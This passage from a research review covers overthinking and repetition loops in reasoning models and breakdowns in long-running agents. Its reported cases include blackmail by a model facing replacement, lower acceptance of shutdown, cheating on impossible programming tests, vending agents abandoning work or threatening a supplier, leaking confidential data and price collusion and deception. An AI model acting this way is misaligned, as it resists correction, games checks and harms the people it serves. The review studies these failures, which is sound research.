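| Logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4 | Accuracy falls | Accuracy rises, falls, then recovers |
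| Logic puzzles, OpenAI's o3 | Accuracy falls | No clear trend |

The results for Claude Opus 4 on the counting task are the best evidence that longer reasoning can itself cause errors. In the other three rows, the difference between the columns suggests that part of the apparent harm came from traces that were long because they had already gone wrong. This is inconclusive because asking for more reasoning changed the length only modestly, and a small change might have no visible effect.

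Longer traces gave models more chances to bring irrelevant details into the calculation. In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving it examples of students with their actual grades largely corrected this. The error seems to come as much from what the model included in its reasoning as from when it stopped.

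Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures. But on standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high as reasoning grew longer. Longer reasoning also changed answers to some questions about a model's own wishes. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. For o3 the share rose slightly, and most other safety tests showed no clear trend.

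Cutting a trace short is another way to control length, and it gives firm evidence of waste. When Marjanović and colleagues limited DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on school mathematics, they could remove nearly half of its output with little loss of accuracy. Caldarella and colleagues also hold the question fixed, comparing an earlier and a later point in the same trace, so the question's difficulty cannot explain why an answer got worse. Their graph of how long answers stay right shows the chance of still being right falling to about 20% some 100 steps after the first right answer, but this result needs more caution because traces that long are likely to come from the hardest questions.

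### Leading models in late 2026

The strongest models still generate a lot of text. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from nine sets of tests. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that the model used 275 million tokens, almost four times the median for competing models, and took an average of 45 minutes per task. Some of this text was probably useful, since the model also had the highest score.

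Other models have improved while taking less time. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task in simulations. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Better results therefore don't always require longer working times, although the comparison doesn't show how much of the saved time was overthinking.

Tests on real work have found that models explore too little. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks that its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades them by the standards it applies to people. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average of 65% for the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. A November update that covered newer versions of both, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*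 (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

Wang and colleagues described models that abandoned a good first idea too soon, whereas the models in Epoch's research tasks relied too heavily on their first attempts. A mathematics problem has one answer that a model can check, but a research plan can nearly always be improved, and it is harder to tell when another attempt would be worthwhile.

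Overthinking was still common in the models that Caldarella and colleagues tested in June 2026, but Qwen3 and InternS1 date from 2025 and are well behind the leading models of late 2026. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra cover length, time and quality, but not the rate of harmful overthinking. To measure that rate, researchers need to cut a reasoning trace at many points and make the model answer at each one. Outsiders cannot do this when a developer hides the full trace, as OpenAI did with o1.

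## Why reasoning models get stuck in loops

Loops are easiest to study in open models, whose full traces anyone can read. In a typical loop, a model works sensibly on a problem for a while, then repeats one sentence until it reaches its output limit, and never gives an answer. One explanation is that language models tend to continue any repetition they have begun. Another is that the model never properly learned the steps that make progress. A third is that it reaches an answer and checks it, but keeps checking even after the check succeeds.

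### Temperature, size and distillation

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a setting called *temperature* controls how closely the model follows those probabilities when it picks one. At temperature $T$, it picks token $i$ with probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}},$$

where $p_i$ is the token's original probability. At $T=1$ the probabilities stay as they are. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest tokens, and at $T=0$ the model always picks the likeliest one. *Distillation* means training one model, the student, on text that another model, the teacher, has written. The teacher is usually larger.

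In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025. They sampled 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures. They counted a response as looping if some stretch of about 30 words appeared in it at least 20 times, because looser definitions mostly caught harmless reuse of a formula. The table shows the results at temperature 0. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

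| Model | Responses that loop |
|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| Llama 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B, distilled from QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 7B, distilled from QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

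Larger models in the same family looped less, and loops became rarer as the temperature rose. The smaller OpenThinker3 student looped 30% of the time, while its teacher looped about 4%. If the student had only copied its teacher's loops, it would have looped about as often, so its higher rate must come from something it failed to learn.

Most models also looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3 1.5B looped on 51% of attempts at the 20 hardest problems and 13% of attempts at the 20 easiest. The Phi-4 models looped more on easy problems because they solved more of them, and after finding the answer they often endlessly repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text". A model can therefore get stuck either because it cannot solve a problem or after it has solved it.

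### A hard step next to an easy one

In one AIME problem, the letters A to L are randomly grouped into six pairs. Each pair becomes a word with its letters in alphabetical order, and the task is to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. OpenThinker3 1.5B correctly counted the possible pairings, but then kept restating that each word is its two letters in order. It never stated the useful fact that if the last word contains G, no pair can consist of two letters after G.

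Pipis and colleagues cut this trace just before the final loop and had both the student and the teacher continue it. At temperature 0, all five of the student's continuations looped and none of the teacher's did. At temperature 0.7, GPT-5 judged that 1 of the student's 50 continuations contained a key insight, compared with 34 of the teacher's. Both models continued the same text, so the text alone did not force the loop.

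Their explanation is that a student hedges when it cannot distinguish the right step from other plausible ones. Suppose that at some point the teacher takes an easy step, such as restating a fact, with probability $p$, and otherwise takes the right next step. If the student cannot distinguish the right step among $n$ candidates, the best it can do is to give the easy step probability $p$ and each candidate

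$$\frac{1-p}{n}.$$

With $p=0.3$, three candidates are enough to make the easy step the most likely, because each candidate has a probability of only 0.23. At temperature 0, the student then always takes the easy step, although its teacher moved forward 70% of the time.

To test this, Pipis and colleagues trained small networks on mazes. A start point led to a hub with five paths, one of which ended at the goal. At each point, the training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. Returning to the start was easy to learn, but choosing the right path at the hub was hard. At temperature 0, the trained network often shuttled between the start and the hub and reached the goal in only 5.5% of mazes, compared with 20% for picking a path at random. When the paths were shorter, the network learned to choose the right one and the loops almost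 disappeared.

Low temperatures are so harmful here because they exaggerate whatever the model has learned, including its errors. Under the temperature formula, a network that assigns a probability of 0.3 to returning and 0.14 to each path returns from the hub 30% of the time at $T=1$, 48% at $T=0.5$ and 90% at $T=0.2$. A network that had learned the right path would return only 1.4% of the time at $T=0.2$.

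High temperature breaks the loop but doesn't correct the error. In a version of the task where the training walks sometimes took wrong paths, the network's walks at $T=1$ averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. The network reached the goal 72% of the time, while a perfect learner nearly always did.

Pipis and colleagues call the preference for the easy step "risk aversion". The network returns to the start because that is the most probable continuation. It does not compare good and bad outcomes, so this preference has little in common with the risk aversion in Gagne and Dayan's account of worry.

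### Making the same mistake again

A model can also loop while taking steps that look like progress. OpenThinker3 1.5B did this on another AIME problem, which was to count the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model made an error that led to a contradiction, detected the contradiction and started again. It then made the same error at least five more times.

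Pipis and colleagues reproduced this pattern in mazes where the training walks chose all five paths equally often and started over after reaching a wrong end. The trained network's probabilities were only slightly off the correct 20% per path, but its top choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits. At temperature 0, it took its favourite path about 12 times per maze and solved 44% of mazes, compared with about 99% at the higher temperatures tested.

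Training the network on walks that were less likely to repeat a path already tried also fixed the problem. The network then solved every maze at temperature 0 and never tried the same path twice. A model that has learned to avoid what has already failed can therefore escape this kind of loop without randomness.

### Numerical loops and statement loops

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 problems that tend to cause loops. Three hundred are long calculations, such as square roots to hundreds of digits, and 400 are puzzles that require careful tracking of many steps, such as the Tower of Hanoi. The instructions require the model to write out every step, which encourages repetitive text. Loop rates on LoopBench are therefore much higher than in ordinary use. On AIME 2025, most of the same models looped on at most one problem in 30.

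In a *numerical loop* the model repeats digits, and in a *statement loop* it repeats sentences. Numerical loops occurred in every type of model, including those with no reasoning training. Models without reasoning training got into statement loops on fewer than 3% of problems, while open reasoning models did so on 4% to 45%. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, looped on about 5% of problems when reasoning, and nearly all of their loops were numerical.

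Duan and colleagues found no significant link between loops and either model size or distillation, which seems to contradict the findings of Pipis and colleagues. Separating the two kinds of loop resolves part of the conflict.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 19.1% | 37.1% | 56.3% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
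| Qwen3 8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |

In both families, statement loops become rarer as models get larger, but numerical loops don't, and in Qwen3 they become more common. The total loop rate therefore obscures the decline in statement loops. The disagreement about distillation remains, but distillation doesn't always produce a model that loops often. One 8B model distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1 looped on only 15% of problems, about half the rate of Qwen3 8B.

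### From repeated ideas to repeated words

Statement loops seem to begin before any sentence repeats. Duan and colleagues sorted the sentences of looping traces into 200 groups by the model's internal activity as it wrote them. The traces began to cycle through the same few groups while the wording was still changing, and exact repetition followed later.

The cycling usually followed an impasse, in which the model could not find a solution but kept trying. Words such as "but" and "wait" became unusually common just before the exact repetition began, and the model gave more weight to earlier uses of them. This evidence comes from comparing 50 looping traces with 50 others. It does not show that the words themselves are harmful, because the impasse could have caused both the words and the loop.

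Once exact repetition starts, it reinforces itself. A model uses a mechanism called *attention* to weigh earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Duan and colleagues found that most of the weight goes to the very beginning of the text and to the most recent tokens. When repeated sentences fill the recent text, the model has little else to draw on, and each new copy makes another more likely.

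A model can learn this tendency from very little data. In the maze task with the hard choice at the hub, Pipis and colleagues replaced one training walk in a thousand with an endless loop between the start and the hub. The network trained on this data behaved normally at first, but after several returns the probability of another return rose towards 1. At a temperature of 0.2, the average number of returns rose from 6 to 34 and the success rate fell from 20% to 10%.

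Small differences in confidence have a large effect over many repetitions. A model with a 10% chance of escaping at each repetition has a 0.5% chance of still looping after 50, while a model with a 0.1% chance of escaping has a 95% chance of still looping.

This also limits the common remedy of lowering the scores of tokens the model has already used. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) proves that a penalty with a fixed maximum only raises the level of confidence at which a loop becomes practically inescapable. For example, if the alternatives carry no penalty, a penalty of 1.5 divides a token's odds by about 4.5, which lowers a probability of 99.99% only to 99.96%.

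Penalties work better before the model's confidence becomes extreme. In *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026), a penalty of 1.5 over a long stretch of text reduced loops in a cut-down model from 44 to 25 and raised the number of problems it solved from 71 to 86. A developer can also intervene at the first token of the loop. *Jais 3* (2026) describes training six models, from 0.9B to 375B, to prefer other plausible tokens at that point.

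### Predicting a loop

Because the model's internal activity changes before its words repeat, Duan and colleagues could try to predict statement loops. A simple classifier gives each sentence $i$ a score $x_i$, which is higher when the activity resembles that of a loop. The method then keeps a running total,

$$S_i=\max(0,\;S_{i-1}+x_i-r),$$

where $r$ is the average score in normal reasoning. A single odd sentence soon fades from the total, while a run of mildly suspicious ones adds up. The alarm sounds if the total stays above a threshold for several sentences.

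Across eight models, the method detected 64% to 76% of loops before they began, on average about 37 to 51 sentences in advance. It also wrongly flagged 24% to 34% of normal traces. Duan and colleagues describe this false-alarm rate as low, but it would be a serious problem in practice. If 100 of 1,000 traces were going to loop, a detection rate of 74% and a false-alarm rate of 28% would produce 74 correct flags and 252 wrong ones. Stopping every flagged trace would do more harm than good, but a flag could still trigger a second check that uses little compute.

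### A conflict with the first guess

A survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, describes two possible internal causes of overthinking. The model may fail to use internal signals that an answer is correct, or its first intuitive answer may conflict with its later reasoning.

The main evidence for a conflict between a model's immediate guess and its reasoning comes from *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025). When DeepSeek-R1 had to count the letter "r" in "strawberry", its immediate guess was two. It then reasoned its way to the correct answer, three, but kept checking. Dang and colleagues measured immediate guesses by making models answer each question 64 times without reasoning. Reasoning traces were 21% to 43% longer when these guesses were further from the final answer. Models took about as long to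 reach their first reasoned answer whether the guesses were close or far, so harder questions probably do not explain the difference.

Dang and colleagues then changed the first guess directly. They trained a distilled Qwen 14B on statements that gave wrong answers to specific letter-counting questions. Its traces on those questions averaged 455 tokens, compared with 356 after training on unrelated wrong statements. Training on the right answers shortened traces from 601 tokens to 412. This is good evidence that a wrong first guess can cause extra checking.

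In another experiment, they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model first reached an answer. The remaining reasoning became 31% to 53% shorter. Accuracy hardly changed on the simple tasks, and on AIME 2025 it rose from 37% to 47%, a gain of three problems out of 30. Some traces that would otherwise have repeated forever now ended. But deleting the question also removes information the model needs to check its answer properly, so this result is weaker evidence about the first guess.

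It makes sense to check an answer that conflicts with an earlier estimate if the estimate is reliable. But on letter counting in Chinese, this model's first guesses were right only 17% of the time, compared with 73% for its reasoned answers. The model should therefore give these guesses little weight, and even less after a careful check has contradicted them.

### Reaching an answer without stopping

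Some damaged models lose the ability to stop before they lose the ability to solve problems. *Pruning* sets many of a model's parameters to zero so that it takes less compute to run. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, pruned several reasoning models and tested them on problems that the original models had solved. When they pruned 60% of a 7B model's parameters instead of 50%, the share of responses that never finished rose from 4% to 17%, while the share that finished with a wrong answer rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%.

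At 60% pruning, 41% of the unfinished traces on a set of mathematics problems already contained the right answer, typically after about 2,100 of the 16,384 tokens allowed. Allowing four times as many tokens hardly improved accuracy. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) describes a similar example in which a model whose parameters had been stored less precisely reached the correct intermediate result, then kept writing "wait" and "but" and never finished.

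Nguyen and colleagues also ran the original model's successful traces through the pruned 7B model and measured the probability it gave to the end-of-reasoning marker at the point where the original had stopped. At 60% pruning, the probability was more than 92%, so the model could still identify a stopping point in a clean trace, although it often failed to reach one in its own. At 70% pruning, the probability fell to about 4%, so the model could no longer identify the stopping point even in a clean trace.

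Part of the difficulty was that the pruned model often followed one repeated paragraph with another. It did so 33% of the time, compared with 3% for the original model. These results come from damaged models of at most 14B parameters, and intact models may loop for other reasons.

### Steering a model towards an answer

Researchers can shorten deliberation by changing a model's internal activity while it runs, which they call *steering*. The activity at one layer of the network is a long list of numbers, $h$. Researchers average it over two kinds of text and subtract one average from the other to get a direction, $v$. They then add a multiple of that direction at every token, so that

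$$h'=h+\alpha v.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. *SEAL* (2025) uses keywords to sort a model's thoughts into those that carry out a step, those that check earlier work and those that change approach, then steers the model towards carrying out steps. When Dang and colleagues applied this method to letter counting, it shortened traces by more than a third and raised accuracy from 73% to 77%. The method reduced checking in general but did not remove a conflicting first guess as a reason for it, since traces with such a guess were still 39% longer than the others, compared with 32% without steering.

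Nguyen and colleagues built a steering direction specifically for stopping. They took reasoning traces that already contained enough to give the right answer, had the pruned model continue each one many times, and compared the continuations that stopped with those that did not. In a 14B model with 60% pruning, steering in this direction raised the share of mathematics responses that finished from 80% to 89%, and accuracy from 68% to 73%. Many of the gains on individual tests were within the noise.

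Blocking repeated phrases also made more responses finish. On programming problems, the share that finished rose from 47% to 60%, but accuracy fell from 38% to 34%, while steering raised accuracy to 43%. This suggests that removing the repeated words is not always enough, though blocking also harms accuracy directly because code often has to repeat phrases.

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) reports that a direction built from a long and a short version of the reasoning for a single example could lengthen or shorten a model's reasoning while maintaining accuracy. However, *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) warns that a constant push away from overthinking can make a model think too little. Even when steering shortens the reasoning, it doesn't identify what made it too long, because the same push could work whatever the cause.

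### Whether a loop is a fault of meta-control

Loops that continue after the model has found the answer, as in the Phi-4 and pruned models, best fit a fault in meta-control. Extra checking after a conflict with a poor first guess also fits, because the model keeps taking steps that are unlikely to improve its answer.

Numerical loops do not fit well as failures to direct thinking. Models with no reasoning training produce them about as often as reasoning models do, and a long calculation can fill the recent text with repeated digits even when every step is correct. The late stage of a statement loop also fits poorly, because by then the recent text largely determines what comes next. The loop in the problem about the letter G fits only partly. The model failed to direct its thinking when it chose a bad next thought, but it did so because it had not learned to find a better one.

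The explanations may therefore apply to different stages of the same loop. An impasse or a conflict first makes the model return to the same ideas, and the repeated text then keeps it repeating. The first stage can also continue without leading to the second. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) has a separate category for traces that reach the output limit while the model is still correcting itself, with no exact repetition.

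There is still little direct evidence that checking fails to lower a model's estimate of error. A thinker whose estimate never falls will check forever, but none of these experiments measured that estimate during a loop. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training models to check solutions greatly reduced the tokens they needed to solve problems. This would be expected if better checks made it easier to stop, but the training may have changed other things too.

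*Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) labels a check unsuccessful if it changes nothing. Counting such checks can't show whether a model checks too much, because a sensible check of a right answer also changes nothing.

A better experiment would start with traces in which a model reached the right answer, checked it successfully and later looped. Researchers could cut each trace shortly after the exact repetition began and run the tests in the table.

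| Test | If repeated text is the cause | If the model never learned the next step | If checks do not register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the repeated passages without changing their meaning | The model finishes | The loop returns | The loop returns |
| Have the teacher continue from the original text | The teacher often loops too | The teacher finishes | The teacher finishes if its own checks register |
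| Measure the model's estimated chance of error after each successful check | The estimate falls | The estimate falls | The estimate stays about the same |

Pipis and colleagues tried something close to the second test, with mixed results. The teacher escaped when it took over before the final loop in the problem about the letter G, and when it took over at the first contradiction in the problem about divisibility by 22. But when it took over later in the divisibility trace, after a long stretch of repetition, all five of its continuations at temperature 0 looped.

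The third test is the most important for meta-control and the hardest to do well. A model's stated confidence may differ from whatever controls its stopping, so researchers would also need to estimate the chance of error from its internal activity. They would have to include traces with wrong answers, because if the estimated chance of error fell after every check, whether or not the answer was right, that would not show that the check's result had affected it.

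## Breakdowns observed in long-running agents

An agent's actions shape what it sees next, so a small misunderstanding can grow over hundreds of steps. The best-documented examples come from Andon Labs, a company that tests how well language models can run small businesses and robots.

### A vending machine and a two-dollar fee

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language models ran a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2, and had to order stock by email, fill the machine, set prices and collect the takings. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Every model had runs that went badly wrong, including the most successful, Claude Sonnet 3.5, which finished with an average net worth of $2,218. The one person who tried the task finished with $844.

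Most of these failures began when the agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of a supplier's expected delivery date, before the goods had arrived, and received an error message. The agent could have solved the problem by checking again later in the day.

In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, Claude Sonnet 3.5 treated the error as a system failure. It also misunderstood the rule for ending a run early, taking the limit to be ten days without sales instead of ten consecutive days of being unable to pay the daily fee. It looked for a support team that did not exist, wrote to imaginary executives and announced that it was closing the business. When the fee continued to be charged, it addressed a report of an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI. It answered further prompts by insisting that the business was dead, at one point citing the laws of physics,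 and its last reply was blank. It still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.

Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, concluded that a supplier had taken its money and sent nothing, though it had checked its stock only once, before the delivery arrived. It emailed the supplier every day and shortened its deadline for legal action from 30 days to one second. The business had started with $500, but in one email it demanded $30,926.50, with $426.50 for the order and 77 days of fees and $30,500 for the destruction of the business.

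A run could also fail without any sign of distress. After making the same mistake about a delivery, OpenAI's o3-mini began typing the names of its tools as text instead of calling them. It did this for about 1,300 messages, each time writing that it was moving on to the next day.

Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the opposite pattern. It declared that its business had failed, begged for something to do and questioned the nature of its existence. Later it began to tell its situation as a story about a listless agent. In the story, the agent checked its email and noticed from a date that the goods had arrived after it had tried and failed to stock the machine. Gemini then restocked the machine and made some sales.

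### A robot, a video game and a geometry problem

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes a breakdown that occurred during the development of a test in which language models steer a small wheeled robot around an office. The robot's battery was running down and its charging dock malfunctioned. The model in control, again Claude Sonnet 3.5, received the same instruction to dock after every failure. Its first two replies sensibly reported that the battery was at 19% and recommended that someone check the dock. After more than twenty attempts, it was writing pages of mock error messages, notes from a therapy session about "docking anxiety" and a musical about the dock.

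Each attempt returned the same readings, and the robot could not repair the dock. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce the episode with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failure, but its reaction was far less extreme than the earlier one.

The incident prompted the researchers to test models under pressure. They made each model believe that its battery was low and its charger broken, then offered to fix the charger in exchange for confidential information on a laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the laptop's screen, perhaps without recognising that it was confidential. GPT-5 refused to send a picture but gave the laptop's location. The researchers didn't make the same requests to a fully charged robot, so these results don't show that the pressure had any effect.

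Gemini 2.5 Pro had milder trouble when it played the video game Pokémon Blue. Whenever its team was low on health, its reasoning kept returning to the need to heal or escape. During some of these stretches it stopped using its route-finding tool, and viewers of the livestream learned to recognise the pattern. So the model's behaviour seemed to change along with its text, although a weakened team also makes the game harder to play. The model also acted on false beliefs, spending many hours looking for an item that exists only in a later version of the game.

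A breakdown can also happen within a single problem. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing before release, describes "answer thrashing" during training. While working out the area of a triangle, the model repeatedly calculated the correct answer, 24, and then wrote 48. It described writing 48 as an accident, suggested that a demon had possessed it, and finally answered 48.

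This episode occurred because the training data contained the wrong answer, so the model had earned more reward for writing 48. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found that a representation promoting "48" was already active while the model was reading the question. Dang and colleagues had deliberately created a milder version of the same conflict in their letter-counting experiment.

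### How often agents break down, and why

Case reports can show that a failure happens, but seldom how often or why. If one of five runs breaks down, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.5% to 72%. Researchers and journalists also have good reason to pick the most striking examples. In August 2025, news outlets reported that Gemini was calling itself a failure and had deleted a project after an apparent crisis of self-worth. Such stories leave out the many sessions in which nothing unusual happened.

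*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) measured how readily nine models produced distressed text in conversations where the user rejected every answer. Many of the questions were number puzzles with no solution. Another language model rated the distress in 4,000 responses from each model on a scale from 0 to 10. A response rated 5 or 6 might include "Why is my brain struggling?"

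Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, scored 5 or more in over 70% of eight-turn conversations. Models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families did so less than 1% of the time. With repeated rejection, Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. The conversations were designed to be frustrating, so these figures are not estimates for ordinary use or long tasks.

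The difference between model families seems to come from post-training, which turns a text-prediction model into an assistant. Before this stage, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models expressed similar amounts of distress. Post-training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. When the models continued a response that began neutrally, 6% of continuations by the post-trained Gemma model were highly distressed, compared with 2% before post-training and none for the post-trained Qwen and OLMo models.

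Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma on 280 pairs of puzzle responses to prefer the calm response in each pair to the frustrated one. Highly distressed responses fell from 35% to 0.3% across all their tests, and scores on mathematics and reasoning did not drop. However, the training was much less effective once a response had become distressed. When the retrained model had to continue an extremely distressed response, 38% of its continuations were still highly distressed.

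For long-running agents, there is better evidence about which causes of failure are unlikely. Backlund and Petersson found that when a vending agent's memory filled up was almost unrelated to when it stopped making sales, with a correlation of 0.17 across nine models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 stopped an average of 51 days after its memory filled, while Claude Haiku 3.5 stopped 24 days before. Financial pressure does not explain the failures well either. When they removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and tended to get stuck waiting for the next day.

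Later models are much better at running the business. *AutoVend* (2026) describes Vending-Bench 2, which extends the task to a simulated year. *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 earned $8,017 on this version, compared with a previous best of $5,478. The problems it lists are price collusion, deception and false claims, which look more like ruthless competence than panic. But *AutoVend* also warns that little can be learned from final earnings about why an agent succeeds or fails, and an agent with a high average could still break down occasionally.

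Anthropic did not see answer thrashing when it tried out Opus 4.6 in ordinary use. In about 2,400 automated test conversations, the model was about as emotionally stable as its predecessor. It could also overthink harmfully without signs of distress. In one research task, it kept changing solutions that already worked and introduced bugs late in the process. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a newer model, Claude Opus 5, reports no new concerning alignment properties, which is a much broader judgement than a rate of breakdowns. The rates for Gemma and Opus 4.6 may not apply to newer models.

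### Inflated harm and distressed language

An agent can express distress without overestimating any danger, as when it writes "I am a failure" but predicts nothing. It catastrophizes only when it makes a distorted prediction or exaggerates a loss. A warning that a business will collapse within 24 hours could count, because it is a prediction that can be wrong. The table separates distress from catastrophizing in the main cases.

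| Case | Inflated estimate of harm | Distressed language | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, vending machine | Yes: expected collapse within a day with over 470 dollars left | Yes | Closed the business and refused to continue |
| Claude Haiku 3.5, vending machine | Yes: claimed 30,500 dollars for the loss of a tiny business | Yes, mostly as anger | Threatened the supplier instead of checking its stock |
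| Gemini 1.5 Pro, vending machine | Yes: wrote of its "last few dollars" with about half its money left | Yes | Gave up |
| o3-mini, vending machine | None apparent | No | Stopped calling its tools |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, robot | Hard to judge, since most of the text was parody | Yes | Kept trying to use a broken dock |
| Claude Opus 4.6, geometry problem | No | Yes | Switched between two answers and gave the wrong one |
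| Gemma 3 27B, number puzzles | No: nothing was at stake | Yes | Apologised and sometimes gave up |

The vending machine agents provide the clearest examples of catastrophizing and show both of its facets. Sonnet greatly overestimated how likely it was to fail soon, and Haiku greatly overestimated how much it had lost. Each overestimate came with a worse decision.

Some of Sonnet's alarm followed from its mistake about the rules. If ten days without sales had ended the run, Sonnet would have been right to expect the end within a day. The observer who counts eight swaps of the bead jars also reasons soundly from a false assumption. Sonnet's mistake is a simpler explanation than a general tendency to plan by the worst outcomes or to expect bad choices later, and the traces cannot rule it out, but it does not explain why Sonnet treated a $2 fee as a matter for the FBI.

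Once Haiku had decided that the supplier had cheated it, it had no reason to check its stock again, so it never made the observation that would have corrected its error. Schulz and Dayan describe the same pattern in people and animals.

To measure catastrophizing properly, researchers would need the agent's own estimates of the risk of failure. They could pause the simulation after a setback, ask the agent how likely the business is to fail, and then resume from that point a hundred times. If the agent said 90% and the business failed in only 20 of the 100 runs, the estimate was far too high. But a pessimistic agent might give up and cause the failure it predicted. A second, more reliable agent should therefore take over in half of the runs, to show whether the business could still have recovered.

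### Experiments on representations of emotion

Distressed language and bad decisions often occur together in these traces, but a hard situation could cause both. Researchers can test whether distress directly affects decisions by steering the model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". They then used the model's internal activity on these stories to build a direction for each emotion, which they could use to steer the model or to measure how active that emotion was.

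The directions respond to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user mentioned taking a painkiller, and only the dose varied. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, activity increased in the "afraid" direction and fell in the "calm" direction.

The directions also affect the model's stated preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between pairs of activities and ranked the activities with Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Steering towards "blissful" while the model read an option raised that option's score by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, an option with an even chance of being chosen would then be chosen 77% of the time. Steering towards "hostile" lowered the score by 303 points, which would reduce an even chance to about 15%.

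Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports effects on more serious decisions. In one set of scenarios, the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail 22% of the time. Strong steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering towards "calm" lowered it. The released version rarely uses blackmail in these scenarios.

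A second experiment used programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. Activity in the "desperate" direction rose after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once a cheating solution had passed the tests. Steering the model towards "desperate" increased cheating, and steering it towards "calm" reduced it. Internal states related to emotion can therefore change a model's decisions as well as its tone.

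The tone of the text did not reliably reveal these effects. When the researchers reduced "calm", the model cheated more and wrote outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." When they increased "desperate", cheating rose by about as much, but the reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical. Even without steering, a representation of panic and anxiety was active in about 0.5% of Opus 4.6's training episodes, including many long reasoning traces that expressed no distress.

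Steering a model away from a negative emotion can make it less safe. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, perhaps because it removed some hesitation. Moderate steering towards "angry" also increased blackmail, but with stronger steering the model revealed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage.

Results from small open models are mixed. Steering Gemma 3 12B towards calm reduced its rate of blackmail from 67% to 13% of runs, but steering the much smaller Gemma 2 2B towards calm and confidence raised its rate of cheating from 26% to 44%.

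Steering experiments show what a representation can do when researchers strengthen it artificially. They do not prove that the same representation caused the failures in the vending machine or the robot, which involved other models, or show whether distressed text has an effect of its own. To test the effect of the text, researchers could take a trace from an agent in trouble, replace the distressed sentences with neutral ones that carry the same information, and compare what the agent does next with each version.

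Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the emotion directions mostly reflect the passage the model is reading or about to write. They found no sign of a lasting mood in the model's internal activity. If an agent seems to despair for hundreds of messages, the despair may persist mainly because the model keeps rereading what it has written.

### A clinical reading and a deflationary one

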